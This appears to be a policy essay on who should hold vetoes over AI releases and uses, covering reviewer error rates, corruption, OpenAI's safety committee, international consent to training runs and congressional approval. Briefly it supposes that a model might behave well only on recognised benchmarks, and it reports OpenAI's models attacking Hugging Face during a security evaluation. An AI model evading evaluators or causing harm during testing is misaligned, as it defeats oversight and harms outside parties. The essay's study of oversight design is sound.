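The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models and 100 are dangerous. Letting any one reviewer block a model, instead of requiring two, stops about 10 more dangerous models and about 219 more safe ones. That is worth doing if releasing a dangerous model does more than 23 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A model that could help someone start an epidemic easily meets that test, but a chatbot that gives bad tax advice probably doesn't. If only 10 of the 1,000 models are dangerous, releasing one has to do about 250 times as much harm as blocking a safe one.

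### Shared tests and shared blind spots

The figure of 0.8 per cent assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that they all use the same test, and that it cannot detect the flaw in one dangerous model in ten. If each reviewer also misses 11 per cent of the other dangerous models, it still misses 20 per cent overall. But when any one reviewer can block a model, 10.1 per cent of dangerous models now pass, more than twelve times as many as before. Adding more reviewers with the same test would never bring the figure below 10 per cent.

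If two bodies must agree to block, the figure is 13.1 per cent. The stricter rule improves safety by only three percentage points but may block nearly ten times as many safe models.

AI reviewers could easily share blind spots like this. A model that recognises a widely used benchmark may behave well for everyone who runs that benchmark. Similarly, three agencies that read the same internal report have only one source.

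Reviewers may also take less care if each expects the others to catch a problem. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss of responsibility along a chain of universities, funders and buyers. In its simple model, a chain of six actors retains about 13 per cent of the responsibility that one accountable body would have. The paper recommends a binding veto, but the model assumes that a veto restores responsibility completely, so it cannot show that a veto would do so. If six bodies shared the veto, each might again leave the hard decision to someone else.

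A government can reduce the overlap by giving reviewers different tests, staff and access to the developer. It could also give each a speciality, such as biological weapons or hacking. Each reviewer would then need the power to block alone, because a rule requiring two to agree to a block would let through a danger that only one was equipped to detect.

### Why several officials can cost more than one

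*Corruption* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) describes what can happen when a company needs permits from several officials who take bribes. An official who demands a larger bribe drives some companies away, and the other officials lose those companies' bribes too. Officials who act separately ignore the others' loss, so together they demand more than a single official would if he controlled every permit.

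Suppose 100 companies want approval, and their gains from it range evenly from nothing to $400 million. A single corrupt official who controls approval collects the most by asking each company for a $200 million bribe. Fifty companies pay, and the official collects $10 billion. If three officials each control a required permit and set their prices separately, each asks for $100 million. A company then has to pay $300 million, so only 25 companies go ahead and the officials collect $7.5 billion in total.

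Dividing the power therefore makes each company that pays hand over more, but the officials collect less overall and 25 more companies are kept out of the market. The officials could collect more by agreeing on a lower price, but each would be tempted to raise their own share a little. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that corruption is especially high under weak governments that do not control their agencies.

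They also argue that bribery does much more damage than a tax, which can be collected openly, because bribery has to be kept secret. A corrupt official therefore has to prefer whatever is easiest to hide. In AI, that might be a quiet change to a chatbot's answers.

Frontier AI differs from the example because it has so few developers. An official who knows a developer's finances might take nearly all it can afford to pay, leaving little for anyone else. Adding officials would then mainly increase the risk that their combined demands exceed what the release is worth and the developer gives up. The last official to decide is in the strongest position, because the developer cannot recover what it has already conceded to the others.

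The opposite arrangement lets a company get the same permit from any of several officials. Competition then pushes bribes towards zero, because a company can go to another official if one asks for a bribe. But a developer with a dangerous model would also look for the most lenient reviewer. In the three-reviewer example, a model would then be blocked only if all three reviewers rejected it, and nearly half of dangerous models would pass.

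Giving several bodies a veto helps protect the public from a single official who would approve an unsafe model. A president who wants to release a friend's unsafe model, or a company that wants to bribe its way to market, has to win over every body. But corrupt refusals become more likely, since each new veto holder is another person who can suppress a model or demand payment to approve it. If each of three bodies independently has a 10 per cent chance of having a leader who would do this, the chance that at least one does is 27.1 per cent. The chance that at least two do is 2.8 per cent, so requiring two bodies to agree on a refusal makes extortion much harder. That rule also lets through a larger number of dangerous models, so it suits moderate risks better than catastrophic ones.

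### Which holders would refuse what others accept?

A new veto holder adds protection only if it sometimes refuses something the existing holders would accept. To do so, it needs different aims or evidence from theirs, and it has to be able to refuse without losing its position.

| Holder | Whose actions it could stop | Would existing players absorb it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | The company's | Partly, because most members have also had votes on the company's board |
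| Allied governments | Developers' training runs | Largely, if they share aims and tests |
| Rival governments | Developers' training runs | No |
| Congress | The executive branch's use of AI | Often, when the president's party controls both chambers |
| Communities exposed to military AI | Transfers by researchers and use by armed forces | No, if they choose their own representatives |

### OpenAI's safety committee

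A nonprofit controls OpenAI's commercial arm. In October 2025 the company reorganised that arm as a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and agreed not to object in return for commitments.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a contract that gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits.

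Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI had to satisfy both states, much as a company in Shleifer and Vishny's account needs several permits, but the two attorneys general made nearly the same demands. California also obtained a promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state, which has no bearing on safety and is a mild case of linkage.

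The committee's chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Fortune (2025) described the committee that November as a panel of four, and Kolter would not say whether it had ever stopped a release. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, quotes this testimony in a review of OpenAI's promises and calls the committee's use of its power encouraging.

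Kolter also said that the company had not pushed back. This could mean that it respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for anything the company strongly opposed. The two formal requests show that the committee is not purely symbolic, but outsiders don't know which models they concerned or how long the delays lasted.

The main reason to expect absorption is that the two boards have mostly the same members. At the time of Not For Private Gain's review, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who was not also a director of the company. A director who has voted for a commercial plan on the company's board is unlikely to block it on the nonprofit's. The legal duty to consider only the mission is a reason to expect otherwise, but it relies on directors being able to set aside interests they must consider in the rest of their work.

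In September 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, added Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano is a researcher who led OpenAI's alignment work until 2021. He is a member of the safety committee but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He appears to meet the memorandum's requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit.

Christiano is also more worried than most company directors are likely to be. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts his subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A member with those views is more likely to refuse a release that the rest of the board would accept, which makes the committee harder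 to absorb. Unless other members have left, though, those who vote on both boards still outnumber Kolter and Christiano.

The appointment also shows how few people are qualified for this work. Christiano is a senior adviser at CAISI, the government's AI testing unit, where he will withdraw from all model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI. That prevents him from judging the same model twice, but the government loses one of its experts for that work. Even without shared members, two bodies that recruit from the same small field may overlook the same things.

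The committee's access to evidence is a bigger weakness than its membership. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit has staff to help them oversee the company. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July after a series of warnings. On 27 June the company's responders had linked suspicious activity to a security evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee knew about any of this. It may have had the authority to intervene, since its right of approval is not limited to releases, but it could not have used that authority without knowing what was happening.

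On 28 September OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) attributes the delay to concerns among the company's researchers and does not mention the committee. The researchers may have acted independently of the committee, or they may have expected it to refuse. OpenAI could settle such questions by publishing when and why the committee has used its power, as *Not For Private Gain* asks. Christiano thinks the public should judge developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

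### Consent to very large training runs

Governments could also require several countries to consent before anyone starts a very large training run. Chips that need renewed approval are one technical way to do this.

Rival governments would be the most independent of the reviewers discussed in this section. China and the United States have their own experts and tests, and neither would approve a project to please the other. Adding a close ally to a group that already includes the United States would change much less than adding a rival, particularly if the ally relied on American evaluations.

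But a rival government's independence has little to do with safety. It may refuse a safe run to stop a competitor from getting ahead, or consent only in exchange for a trade concession or a copy of the model. The problem gets worse as more governments must consent. If each government independently had a 90 per cent chance of approving a particular safe run, the chance that all would approve it would be 59 per cent with five governments and 35 per cent with ten.

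Requiring four of five governments to consent would stop any one of them from using a veto to extract concessions from the others. It would also let four friendly governments override the fifth. A country that expected to be overridden on something it considered a threat to its survival would probably not join, or would leave and train its own models.

It also matters whether a project needs consent to start or its opponents need consent to stop it. Sahoo and colleagues present the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for veto power because it inspects nuclear facilities, but its inspectors can only examine and report. The agency can refer a serious breach to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a binding response. A permanent member can therefore protect itself or an ally that has broken the rules. An AI treaty designed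 this way would make a dangerous run hard to stop once it had begun. If every large run needed consent to start, a disagreement between governments would prevent it from starting.

Either design works only if the parties can detect secret training, since a refusal does little to constrain a government that can train in secret. Nuclear-armed states may already have an informal veto, because they could threaten a country whose AI project frightened them. But there is no agreed standard of evidence for making such a threat, and making one risks war.

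### Congress and the government's own AI

The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes a veto over the government instead of over developers. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. Federal agencies could not use AI for these purposes until Congress passed a law approving the particular system. Narrow AI tools, development and testing would be exempt. Officials and suppliers who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

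To get approval, the president would send Congress a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and who could use it. The process would resemble the Senate's confirmation of senior officials. The argument is that a system able to do the work of a whole department deserves at least as much scrutiny as the person who runs that department. A system built to obey would also lack a civil servant's fear of prosecution for carrying out an illegal order.

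The institute gives the example of a system that combines lawfully collected records from many agencies, identifies possible crimes and recommends prosecutions. It could find thousands of crimes that investigators had missed, but a malicious government could also use it against political opponents while ignoring crimes by its allies. Defendants would find it very hard to prove in court that prosecutors had singled them out.

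A mistaken refusal does less harm here than when a regulator blocks a company's product. Investigators would continue working as they do now, and companies could still sell the same model to everyone else. There would be losses, for example if investigators had to wait months for a bill before using a system that could find kidnapped children. But the veto would not let an official extract favours from a developer or suppress a model that journalists wanted. Members of Congress could still trade their votes for something unrelated, such as a federal project in their district, though they would be bargaining with the president.

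The main weakness of a congressional veto is absorption, in which Congress stops acting as a separate check. If the president's party controls both chambers, its leaders may approve whatever the White House sends. The opposition would still have a veto as long as the Senate requires 60 of 100 votes to end debate on most bills. Without that rule, Congress would go from a strong check to almost none whenever the president's party won control of both chambers.

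The institute also wants Congress to have its own AI research office, with separate staff for the majority and minority parties. The two groups would have different aims, so one would probably look for problems that the other preferred to ignore. But the office would rely heavily on evaluations by outside organisations and the executive branch. Its staff might find errors in those evaluations, but they could not find a danger that no test was designed to reveal. It would be worth funding the office to run at least some tests of its own.

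Congress would have more than a veto because it could amend each proposal, and Montesquieu counted amending as part of enacting. Legislators would therefore have some directive power over the government's own tools. That is less worrying than the same power over a private company's products, because they would be setting limits on the state.

Congress's position is much weaker once it has approved a system. To withdraw permission, it would have to pass another law, which the president could veto, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The institute suggests expiry dates for particularly risky systems. Expiry dates should be standard for every protected use, because the president would then have to win a new vote when an approval lapsed.

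The strongest objection is that Congress is too divided and slow to judge complex technology. The institute accepts that this concern is reasonable, but thinks transforming the executive branch with AI would be disastrous without more congressional oversight. Gridlock does less harm when it leaves police and prosecutors working as before, so the objection counts more against a congressional veto over private models than against one over the executive branch's use of AI.

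Anthropic also exercised a veto over government use when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. A statutory ban would cover every supplier, and the threat of penalties would give each one a reason to refuse.

### Communities exposed to military AI

Sahoo and colleagues want the people most exposed to military AI to hold a binding veto, such as people whom automated weapons might target, minorities under heavy surveillance and migrants who have to submit to biometric identification. They argue that universities and companies currently write ethics statements that nobody has to obey. An institution that turns down military money loses it to a less scrupulous competitor, and a record of careful deliberation can substitute for changing the decision.

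The veto would apply to the transfer and use of AI, not to research or publication. Specified triggers would include credible evidence of military use, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups, or violations of international law. On the committees holding the veto, representatives of the affected communities would have the same voting power as technical experts. The process would include appeals and protection from retaliation. Universities could create these committees without a new treaty, and funders could make them a condition of grants.

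These veto holders would be hard to co-opt, because they bear harms that generals, ministers and software companies do not. They may also know things that other reviewers miss, such as how often a recognition system misidentifies people in their neighbourhood. They would then be less likely to share a government laboratory's mistakes.

Representatives lose their independence if a ministry or company picks them. Communities also disagree among themselves. People in a city under bombardment may fear an army's AI weapons and still want AI air defences, and a veto triggered by any "military use" would cover both. A foreign government could try to capture a committee to weaken an opponent's defences. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the risk of capture by hostile actors and call for studies of real veto decisions.

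They also want communities to direct institutions' money towards research that serves peace and justice. That goes beyond a veto, because the committee would choose what researchers build. A university could give the committee either power without the other.

A university committee would have little effect on frontier models, which private companies build, and an army can usually find another supplier if one refuses. The veto would achieve more if it applied to the government's decision to use a system. This is easiest to arrange within one country, where the people affected can vote. A city could require its elected council to approve any AI surveillance by the police, with a separate vote for representatives of the districts under observation. People in a country where a foreign army deploys its weapons have no such vote unless the foreign government agrees to give them one.
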